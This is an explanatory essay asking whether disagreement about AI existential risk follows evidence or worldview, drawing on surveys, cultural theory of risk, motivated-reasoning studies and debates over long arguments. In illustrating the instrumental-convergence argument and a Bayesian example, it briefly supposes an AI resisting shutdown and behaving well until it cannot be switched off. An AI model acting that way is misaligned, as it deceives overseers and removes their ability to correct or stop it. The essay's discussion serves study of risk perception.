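# Do Differences in Concern about AI Risk Follow Evidence or Worldview?

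## What surveys of AI risk measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause large-scale harm, for instance if people used it to build weapons or if AI systems pursued goals that humans could no longer check. People disagree widely about how likely such harm is and how much they should worry about it. Since at least 2016, researchers have tried to measure these differences with opinion polls, surveys of AI scientists and forecasting exercises.

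The differences are large even among people who have studied the subject. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants for eight weeks of reading and argument. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), and half were specialists who worried about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median worried participant began at 25%. The Institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap shows how far apart informed people can be but is little evidence of how many people hold each view.

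People may differ in their concern about AI risk because one side knows something the other does not, or because the two sides interpret the same facts through different worldviews. Any test of these explanations depends on survey answers, and the surveys' questions differ a good deal.

### Worry, probability, top worry and priority

Headlines about "AI fears" draw on at least four kinds of survey question. The least specific kind is about general worry. The polling company YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 American adults a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked; 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Someone who ticked "concerned" might have been thinking of extinction, their job or a child's homework. Other pollsters ask about specific harms, and the answers vary with the harm. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73%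 of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Even when a question names a specific outcome, a person can be "very concerned" about it because it seems likely or because it would be very bad. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. They acknowledged that their results could not distinguish the scenarios respondents thought especially probable from those they thought especially disastrous.

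Asking for the probability of a stated event removes that ambiguity. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers for the chance that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Numbers like this need careful interpretation because answers vary widely. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

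People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without ranking it among their top issues. The clearest evidence comes from a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Of these voters, 27% called extinction from AI likely, and 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of those who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely and presumably had other concerns about AI.

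The question format also affects the answers. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about 1,450 British adults to write down, without a list of options, the three things most likely to end humanity within a century. About 9% mentioned AI, against 58% for climate change. An earlier YouGov poll offered a list, and about 17% picked AI. Some people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and others may feel silly writing it down.

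The last kind of question is whether reducing the risk should be a priority. Many pollsters use a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that places the risk of extinction from AI among the world's priorities, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll of American voters that July, 70% agreed. People can agree without thinking extinction is likely. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 forecasting tournament, reported that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. They still gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among threats to humanity.

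One person can consistently give all four answers. Ruth, an invented respondent who runs a pharmacy, likes the AI tool that checks her prescriptions and does not tick "concerned" on YouGov's list. When a pollster asks her for the probability that AI ends humanity this century, she says 2%. Her top two issues are prices and her father's care. But she strongly agrees that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, because a 2% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

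Ruth's answers are consistent because they are about different things. Her feeling is about the AI she encounters, and her 2% is a judgement about one event. Her top issues are whatever presses on her this year, while her view on priority reflects both the size of the loss and the odds. A journalist could call her relaxed about AI after seeing only her feelings or top issues, or alarmed after seeing only her answer on priority. So from here on, "concern" means how worried people say they are, and "probability estimate" means a number they give for a stated outcome.

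### How large a harm, and who is answering

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI. Existential risk is narrower: the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity cannot recover. Researchers broadly agree on what existential risk means but set its boundaries differently. In the Institute's 2023 project, a collapse counted only if it lasted at least a million years. Researchers have not agreed on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, so an estimate of catastrophic risk means little without its threshold.

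Two studies set very different thresholds for catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks and called an outcome catastrophic if it brought harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), used "catastrophe" only for events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. It set a far lower threshold for a "major harm event".

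| Source | What had to happen | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event | AI experts | 62% by 2050 (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation | AI experts | 21.5% by late 2030, from dangerous AI capabilities alone (mean) |
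| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 1% by 2030 if AI advances rapidly, 0.08% if slowly (medians) |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or disempowerment as severe and lasting | AI researchers | 5%, with no end date (median) |

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the risk of a "catastrophic" outcome twenty times as high as the Institute's experts did. Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophic". A financial loss with no deaths could meet the lower of the two thresholds. Some of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, since a few very high answers can raise a mean without changing the median. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts may have pictured different harms when they judged the same risk.

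Surveys of AI risk cover three broad groups of people. Polls of the public sample ordinary adults, and pollsters usually weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age and education. Surveys of AI researchers go to people who build or study the technology. Grace and colleagues, for example, wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. Forecasting studies compare superforecasters, who are skilled at prediction in general, with "domain experts", whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject.

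The Institute's 2026 figures come from a panel that surveys the same members of the public, experts and superforecasters over time. The public's median for the major harm event was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. On extinction the order seems to reverse, with Rethink Priorities' figure for Americans at 15% and the researchers' at 5%. This comparison is rough because the two numbers come from separate surveys with different wording, but it is a reason to distrust any general claim that the public worries more, or less, than experts.

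### Worldview, expertise and familiarity

The word "worldview" is used for two quite different things. A *value worldview* is a person's religious, political and cultural commitments, such as political ideology, that they hold independently of AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Ideology was therefore a very weak predictor of this concern in 2023 and a moderate one in 2026.

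An *epistemic worldview* is a person's general expectation of how the world works and what counts as good evidence. In the standard example, from the 2023 project, sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps were much use for prediction. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight, and they started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. These assumptions set a person's *prior*, the probability they give a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Two people with very different priors can read the same paper, both shift their estimates in the direction it supports, and still end up far apart.

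There are also two kinds of knowledge about AI. *Technical expertise* is training or work in building or studying AI systems. *Familiarity with the arguments* means knowing the specific concepts that people use to argue that AI is dangerous. One of these is "instrumental convergence", the idea that an intelligent agent will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its main goal. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with graduate-level or professional experience of machine learning how well they knew various terms. Only 2% had little or no acquaintance with logistic regression, a basic statistical method in their field, compared with 63% for instrumental convergence. Conversely, a philosopher may know every step of the argument but be unable to train a model.

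### Reading the statistics

A *correlation* measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Field found a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so people who knew the term agreed somewhat less. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.05, which means that familiarity with the term is associated with roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion.

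A *regression coefficient* is how much the predicted answer changes when one trait changes by one unit, and *controlling for* other traits means comparing people who are alike on them. Suppose a town has 100 religious adults and 100 who are not religious. Of the religious, 80 are old and 20 are young; of the others, 20 are old and 80 are young. In both groups, 60% of the old and 30% of the young worry about AI. Then 54 of the religious and 36 of the others worry, a gap of 18 points, and a pollster could truthfully report that religious people in this town worry more. But the gap disappears when old people are compared with old people and young with young. With age controlled for, the coefficient on religion is zero and the coefficient on age is 30 points.

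Real coefficients are harder to read because their size depends on the unit, so a coefficient on age that looks negligible can matter over a lifetime. Rethink Priorities used gender, ethnicity, education, age and vote together to model which Britons named each threat to humanity. For climate change, the coefficient on age was −0.07 for every five years. This is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so for two people twenty years apart but otherwise alike, the difference is −0.28, and the older one's odds of naming climate change are about a quarter lower.

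A *selection effect* is a distortion that occurs when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. In the imaginary town, 90 of the 200 adults (45%) are worried. If a third of the worried adults return the questionnaire but only a tenth of the others do, the pollster gets 30 worried replies and 11 unworried ones, and reports that 73% of the town is worried.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. The median was 5% among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, whose question Kestin and Soares had adapted. Most of that difference probably comes from who attends such a talk. Some may come from the Harvard question,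 which also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, or from the more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys. Who chooses to respond can also distort surveys of experts. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, as did about 10% of those Field contacted.

A *predictor* of concern is a trait statistically associated with it, whether or not the trait causes it. To understand differences in concern, we need to know which traits predict it, how strongly they do so when other traits are held constant, and whether they explain *why* people believe what they do. The last question is much harder to settle. Field's correlation of −0.23, for example, has several possible explanations. Learning about instrumental convergence may make researchers take catastrophe more seriously, or researchers who already worry may be more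 likely to read about it. Working in AI safety may also lead people both to learn the term and to worry more, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a single fellowship programme.

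## The view that concern follows worldview

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and an ordinary person's opinion about one has almost no effect on whether it happens. Some philosophers argue that people in this position tend to believe whatever suits their social surroundings, because being wrong does them no harm, the evidence is too complicated for them to check, and their friends notice which side they take. If so, people's concern about AI should depend heavily on commitments and habits of thought that they had before they heard of AI risk.

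### Fear and the social order

The anthropologist Mary Douglas noticed that people in many societies blame sickness, famine and other misfortunes on those who break the rules. She thought this helped hold a society together by discouraging people from breaking rules and directing resentment at anyone who did. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this idea to American disputes over air pollution and nuclear power. Their *cultural theory of risk* is, roughly, that people fear what threatens the social order they favour.

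Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much control the collective has over the individual, and "grid" is how far fixed ranks and roles determine what a person may do. High and low values of each give four types, and later writers matched each type with a view of nature. The theory is older than modern AI, but it is fairly easy to infer from it what each type would think about AI.

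| Type | Group | Grid | Picture of nature | Expected view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Fragile | Dangerous, because it gives a few companies wealth and power over everyone else |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Robust | Mostly beneficial; warnings are a pretext for regulation |
| Hierarchical | High | High | Safe within limits that experts can identify | Acceptable while the proper authorities supervise it |
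| Fatalist | Low | High | Capricious | Possibly disastrous, but nobody can do anything about it |

On this view, the prediction that egalitarians will distrust AI companies is firmer than the prediction that they will believe AI could cause extinction. They might think that talk of extinction makes the companies' products sound more impressive and distracts from lost jobs. Individualists should be likely to resist most warnings, though they might accept warnings about governments using AI to watch their citizens. Hierarchical people should judge a warning largely by its source, discounting a protest group but listening to a national security agency. They should be particularly troubled by the idea of a machine that stops obeying the people in charge of it.

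Fatalists could think a catastrophe likely and still not care much about preventing it. This could explain why many American voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. However, someone busy with rent and childcare could give the same answers.

These derivations also illustrate a common complaint, that the theory can accommodate almost any result. It can explain why egalitarians would worry about extinction and also why they would dismiss it as corporate hype. Critics such as the anthropologist Åsa Boholm have also called the theory circular. A researcher who identifies egalitarians by their distrust of big business, for instance, learns little from finding that they distrust big AI companies. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, did find that people's scores on worldview scales correlated with the dangers they feared. Other researchers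 replied that the scales were unreliable and explained only a modest share of the differences between people.

### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, tried to add the psychological mechanism that Douglas's theory lacked. His *cultural cognition* thesis is that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they identify with. The main rival explanation is that people misjudge risks because they know too little science or reason badly about numbers.

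Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) compared the two explanations in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and tested their knowledge of basic science and skill with numbers. They also measured respondents' values, contrasting "hierarchical individualists", who favour clear social ranks and dislike collective interference, with "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective provision.

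People who knew more science worried very slightly less about climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were the problem. Values made a far larger difference. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15. Higher scores on tests of science knowledge and numeracy went with more concern among egalitarian communitarians and less among hierarchical individualists, so the gap was widest among the highest scorers. The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

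Kahan and colleagues suggested that it makes sense for individuals to share the views of the people around them. An oil worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose friends, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither can change the climate alone, so each is better off agreeing with the people nearby, and someone who is good with evidence will be better at finding reasons to agree. The harm comes when millions of people do this and the country cannot settle on the facts. The researchers called this interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

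The gap between the two groups was over four points on a ten-point scale, but knowledge widened it only a little. The correlations between test scores and concern were 0.08 in one group and −0.12 in the other, so test scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in concern within either group. The study is good evidence that values and concern about the climate go together, but much weaker evidence that learning more makes people disagree more.

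Kahan's mechanism also requires that people's opinions on an issue signal which group they belong to. AI was hardly such an issue for American liberals and conservatives in 2023, though it had become more of one by 2026. In some smaller communities, such as AI laboratories and online forums, a person's view on extinction risk from AI may have signaled membership for much longer. If cultural cognition affects concern about AI, its effects could be stronger in these communities than among the general public.

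### What later experiments found

Kahan and three co-authors then ran an experiment, described in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), in which they showed people a small table of results from a made-up study and asked what the results meant. The table was easy to misread. Suppose that 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 80 of 100 who did not use it. More users than non-users recovered, but the recovery rate was 67% with the cream and 80% without it, so the cream seems to have done harm.

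People who were good with numbers interpreted a table of figures much more accurately than others when it was about a skin treatment. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying guns, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among those best with numbers. They seemed to use their skill only when they disliked the obvious reading.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had blamed small and unrepresentative samples. So Stagnaro and colleagues tested five divisive topics, including gun control, on a high-quality national sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers agreed was representative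 enough.

They found that political identity did affect how people read the table. Participants were about 9 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side. But more numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, unlike in the original study, political bias was clearest among the less numerate, though that difference could have been chance. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) similarly found that more numerate people were less biased overall, and that numeracy did not strengthen the influence of their existing attitudes.

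The claim that values affect how people read evidence has held up better than the claim that cleverness makes the effect worse. We should therefore not assume that teaching people about AI will polarise them, or that educated people who disagree about AI are just better at defending their side.

### Bias or different priors?

People who draw different conclusions from the same evidence may not be biased. Suppose Nadia and Owen read about a laboratory test in which an AI system tried to avoid being switched off. Both think this result is three times as likely if AI will eventually escape human control as if it will not. Under *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, each should triple their odds of a loss of control. Nadia started at 1%, so her odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. Owen started at 30%, so his odds go from 30:70 to 90:70, or about 56%. The gap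 between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 53, although they gave the evidence the same weight.

Reasoning is politically motivated, in Kahan's sense, when loyalty to a group determines the *weight* a person gives the evidence. If Nadia dismissed the test because she dislikes the people publicising it, she would multiply her odds by one and stay at 1%. A pollster who compared her answer with Owen's could not easily tell whether she had dismissed the test out of loyalty or had updated properly from a low prior.

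People often judge a study's quality partly by whether its conclusion seems plausible to them. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, people who do this but also apply sound independent standards will still reach more accurate beliefs, only more slowly.

In their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) call it plausible that prior beliefs and desires usually both affect people's reasoning. People often already believe what they want to be true, which makes the two hard to separate. In *Of preferences and priors* (2024), Celniker and Ditto tried to separate them in four experiments with 4,010 people by asking some participants to judge a study's methods before they knew its results. Both prior beliefs and preferences biased the judgements. Stagnaro and colleagues likewise found that political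 identity still made a difference of about 8 points after they controlled for prior beliefs. Different priors therefore explain some of the apparent bias in political disputes but probably not all of it. That proportion may differ for AI, where party loyalties are newer and priors vary enormously.

### Why religion could push either way

The philosopher Torres (2017), in *How religious and non-religious people view the apocalypse*, points out that human extinction is incompatible with the usual teachings of Christianity and Islam. Both hold that each person has an immortal soul and that humanity will finally be divided between heaven and hell, so there would always be people.

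Torres cites an online survey of almost 600 people by Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee, who reported that Christians overwhelmingly did not believe humans would become extinct. In *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (2009), Tonn found that 45% of respondents expected extinction, and that secular people were more likely to expect it than Protestants. People who thought that humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect it, which is roughly what cultural theorists would expect of fatalists. But many of those who expected extinction thought it was 500 to 1,000 years away, and others thought it was 5,000 or more years away. The survey is evidence about religion and belief in extinction in general, but provides very little evidence about AI this century.

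Torres infers that religious people will worry less about catastrophes that could wipe out humanity. That doesn't follow from the doctrine alone. A Christian who is certain that humanity will survive can still dread a disaster that kills four billion people. The doctrine should lower a believer's estimate of the probability of extinction, but it doesn't settle how likely catastrophes with survivors are.

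The belief that God is in control can make any disaster seem less urgent. Torres gives the example of Tim Walberg, an American congressman and former pastor, who told constituents that God would take care of climate change if it were a real problem. The British Christians and Muslims in a 2014 study also felt little urgency about the climate, partly because they believed in an afterlife and in divine intervention.

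Someone who thinks extinction is impossible gives it a prior probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so no discovery about AI could change that person's mind. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should give a coherent hypothesis a probability of zero. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, objects that only an ideally rational being who had worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs could follow this rule. Perhaps few people who believe that God would prevent extinction are completely certain of it. Someone who is 99.9% sure can still change their mind, though it would take a lot of evidence.

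Other religious ideas give believers a reason to worry more. Many Christians believe that God made humans in his image, which sets them apart from everything else on Earth. Torres describes a 2016 Pew Research Center poll in which the most religious Americans were also the most wary of using gene editing, brain implants and synthetic blood to enhance people. They were more likely to say that such things meddled with nature and crossed a line. They could naturally feel the same about a machine that talks and reasons like a person, and accuse its makers of playing God.

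It is less clear how belief in the end times affects concern about AI. Torres notes that a few fringe Christians have identified AI as a possible Antichrist. They presumably think a catastrophe involving AI is quite likely, but if they also think God has ordained it, they may see little point in trying to stop it.

Together, these ideas suggest that religious people would consider extinction less likely than secular people with similar views about technology do, but would feel at least as uneasy about AI itself. A poll that measures only how "concerned" people are would mix these two effects, which could cancel out.

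### Long arguments and track records

Epistemic worldviews could matter even among people who share a religion and a political party. The case for existential risk from AI has often rested on a chain of theoretical steps: companies will build AI that is far more capable than people, the AI will have goals its makers did not intend, it will seek power to achieve them, and people will fail to stop it. Some people think a careful argument of this kind can justify a high probability estimate, while others want a *base rate*, or how often similar things have happened before.

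Suspicion of long arguments has a simple mathematical basis. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. At 80% a step, it falls to about 11%. People who trust such arguments more can answer that several arguments may support the same conclusion, so it could still be true if one of them fails.

Base rates also have a weakness, because someone has to choose which past cases count as similar. Humanity has survived every previous technology, which suggests a low risk. The worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project started instead from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, which suggests a higher risk.

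In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described a similar split in AI safety research. People who take the "engineering" approach look at current and past systems, and work on problems that are already serious or that are minor now but likely to grow. People who take the "philosophy" approach think about very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

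Engineers and philosophers agree that an AI system pursuing the wrong objective is a problem. An engineer might point to social media feeds that promote whatever keeps people scrolling, while a philosopher might use a general argument about intelligent agents to conclude that the problem could threaten humanity. Steinhardt wrote that committed engineers tend to find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, and that committed philosophers tend to think most engineering work does little for long-term safety.

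Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side and came to think that the engineering view gives reasons to take thought experiments seriously. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt argued that AI systems have repeatedly changed in kind as they grew in scale. Machine learning, for example, dates from the 1950s but became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s. Steinhardt concluded that the history of AI should lead us to expect future systems to differ from present ones in ways that present ones do not reveal. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) proposed using thought experiments alongside the two usual guides to future AI, current systems and human beings.

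A reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from observing real systems, so the philosophers had not shown that they could predict anything better. Steinhardt replied that each approach had its own strengths. Steinhardt thought most researchers relied on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and that something nearer to half and half would be better. But Steinhardt also criticised the philosophers for underrating experiments, believing that we can learn a surprising amount from them about later systems.

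This exchange shows that an epistemic worldview can respond to evidence, since Steinhardt changed position partly from watching machine learning develop over a decade. It is less clear that many people change their worldview in this way. Someone who gives no weight to abstract arguments may put the chance of extinction at 1% in a survey without ever having considered whether it could happen.

### Does a worldview discredit a belief?

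People often argue as if concern about AI, or the lack of it, would be unjustified if it depended on worldview. In *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson discuss the complaint "you only believe in God because you were raised in a Christian household". Similar complaints about AI are easy to invent, such as "you only worry because everyone in your social circle does" or "you only scoff because your salary depends on it".

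*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) examines when such complaints succeed. An influence on a belief is irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction about meaning that those from Harvard tended to reject, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he might have held the opposite view if he had gone to Harvard.

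One response is that Cohen should ignore where he studied and look only at his reasons. If they are good, he was lucky to have gone to Oxford. Vavova rejects this because evidence that we have made a mistake is still evidence. If I learn that a hypnotist made me believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, I should doubt it, even though the hypnotist has nothing to do with Maine. But irrelevant factors influence nearly everything we believe, and giving it all up would be absurd. Vavova concludes that such an influence should worry us when it gives us evidence of error, which it often doesn't.

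Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, put the case against politically motivated beliefs more strongly. They imagine one student who accepts human-caused climate change because everyone at home approves of that view, and another who denies it because everyone at home approves of denial. Neither thinks critically about it. The first student is right and has heard the good evidence, but Carter and McKenna argue that the belief is still unjustified, since the student accepts the evidence only because it is socially approved. They respond to the objection that trusting recognised authorities is usually sensible by saying that it depends on why one trusts them. A student who has reason to think the authorities are likely to be right is in a better position than one who just goes along with them.

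The same argument applies to both sides of the AI debate. A student who fears extinction because the clever people in a reading group fear it has the same problem as an engineer who dismisses the risk because colleagues would laugh. So if worldview discredits beliefs about AI, it discredits calm as much as alarm, and we are no closer to knowing how large the risk is.

Nobody can interpret evidence without some prior expectations, and people may have good reasons for theirs. For example, someone who expects slow change may have seen many exciting technologies arrive late. But Hutmacher and colleagues argue that it is rational to judge new evidence by old beliefs only if one acquired those beliefs rationally. They doubt that people always do so, since people choose which sources to trust.

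One practical way to test whether a person's view of AI risk comes from their priors is to check whether they apply their standards consistently. A person who distrusts long theoretical arguments about AI should also distrust them about economics or the climate. Vavova notes that even if reasonable people can have different standards of evidence, someone who breaks their *own* standards has made an error. If a person demands a track record from people who warn about AI, but not from people who promise that it will cure cancer, their view probably comes from something other than a prior.

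A worldview can affect how likely someone thinks an outcome is, or how much that outcome concerns them, and the difference matters. Two people might both think there is a 5% chance that AI systems end up running the world while humans live on in comfort. One is horrified because she cares deeply about self-government, while the other does not mind much because he cares mostly about comfort. Their values explain the whole difference in their concern, and neither has made a mistake about the facts. Values are a legitimate reason to find an outcome worse, but disliking an outcome, or the people who warn about it, is not evidence about how likely it is.

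## The view that concern follows knowledge

The main alternative to the worldview explanation is that people disagree about AI because some know more than others. People who hold this view disagree about what the better-informed believe. Many AI safety researchers think that people who learn the arguments for catastrophe come to worry about it, while many engineers think that people who understand AI stop worrying about extinction and worry instead about bias, fraud and lost jobs.

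### The familiarity argument

The safety researchers' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whether future AI could cause an existential catastrophe depends on questions that ordinary work in AI does not raise.
2. There are specific arguments about those questions, and most people, including many AI researchers, do not know them.
3. The arguments are good enough that most people who understood them would raise their probability estimates.
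4. So people who are unconcerned are mostly people who do not know the arguments.

The first step is the most convincing. Someone who trains a model to spot tumours has to know about data, error rates and computing costs, but not about what a system might do if it could plan better than the people supervising it. For most of the field's history no system could do that, and a researcher could have a distinguished career without considering the question.

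For example, 35% of respondents in Field's survey agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The instrumental convergence argument is a direct reply to this. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to win as many contracts as possible. The agent can't win any while it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps it win contracts, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Avoiding shutdown would help with almost any other goal too. A capable enough system might behave well until nobody could switch it off. If respondents have never come across this argument, their agreement with the survey statement doesn't show that they reject it.

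The third step is weaker. Knowing the arguments properly includes knowing the replies, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives both. Its first argument is that people will build highly competent AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, and one reply is that it's unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. A careful reader could finish the list either more worried or less worried than before.

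Checking whether people who know the arguments are worried doesn't settle whether concern follows knowledge, because people who already worry are more likely to seek the arguments out. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), described a subtler version of this problem. People hear a first argument for an unusual claim, and only those who find it convincing bother to hear the second, and so on.

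Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of five arguments, and at every stage 70% of the listeners are convinced enough to continue. Then 240 people hear the fifth argument and 168 of them accept it. A survey would find that 70% of those who have heard all five arguments believe the conclusion. But if all 1,000 had heard all five, and believing the conclusion required accepting each one, only the same 168 would believe it, which is 17%. The believers would also feel very secure, because whichever argument a sceptic rejected, most people who had heard it accepted it.

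A commenter called 1a3orn added that weak early arguments can protect a movement by driving critics away before they reach the later arguments, which then meet little opposition. Another commenter, Raemon, objected that we can do better than count believers. He had spent years reading critics of AI risk and became more worried partly because many of them seemed not to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that critics' bad replies are some evidence, but thought the filtering of critics was strong enough to limit how much we can learn from those replies.

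This filtering happens to true claims as well as false ones, so it is not evidence against the arguments. But it does mean that if many well-read people believe the arguments, that is only weak evidence that the arguments are right.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known defence of the opposite view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will probably change the world as electricity and the internet did, through a gradual process that people can influence.

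They divide that process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion happens as people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. In slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and notes that we can't tell from testing a model whether a product is useful. An AI system might pass a medical exam, for example, but a hospital would still have to connect it to patient records, train staff and decide who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such high-stakes settings to lag decades behind technical progress.

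Slow adoption gives people time to find failures while the damage is still limited. Companies also have a commercial reason not to give important jobs to systems they can't control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. But they think the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI is incoherent, and give more weight to harms such as inequality, job losses and surveillance.

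On this argument, experience might reduce fear of extinction because someone who has spent years getting AI products to work in banks or hospitals knows how much has to happen between an impressive test result and real use. A researcher who can train a model but never leaves the laboratory may lack this knowledge.

However, experience with today's systems may not help much in judging later ones. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them, an AI system that writes software can do some of the work of fitting AI into a business. A dangerous system might also cause harm without spreading widely, because an AI company could use it for its own research before any hospital bought it. Steinhardt points out that AI has repeatedly changed in kind as it grew, which is another reason not to rely on familiarity with current models.

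A critic suggests in *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that their essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing the wish. That may explain why some readers like the essay, but it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. More important, they present the essay as a statement of a worldview. Two people could know equally well how long electricity took to spread and still disagree about whether AI is similar enough to electricity for that to matter.

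### The certainty trough

Knowing a technology from the inside doesn't always make people confident in it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers and officials came to trust the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the figures knew how many doubtful assumptions lay behind them. Officials who used the figures but had no part in producing them were more confident. Opponents and people committed to rival weapons were also doubtful. Uncertainty was therefore high among those closest to the technology, dipped in the middle and rose again with distance. MacKenzie called the dip the *certainty trough*. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he called it an oversimplification to expect insiders to be confident and the ignorant to be fearful.

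In 2001, for example, the British government used mathematical models to decide which farm animals to slaughter to stop foot-and-mouth disease. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) draws on published reports and 24 interviews with scientists, officials and advisers. The government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had projected "what the outcome would be" under different control measures. Modellers were more doubtful in private. One described how hard it was to persuade officials to rely on a model while explaining that it was wrong.

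The modellers did not always share their doubts, partly because they feared that officials would then ignore good advice. Insiders may therefore sound more confident in public than they are. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate makers from users, because scientists in many places contributed to each model. Makers and users are also hard to separate in AI, where one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third depends on the product.

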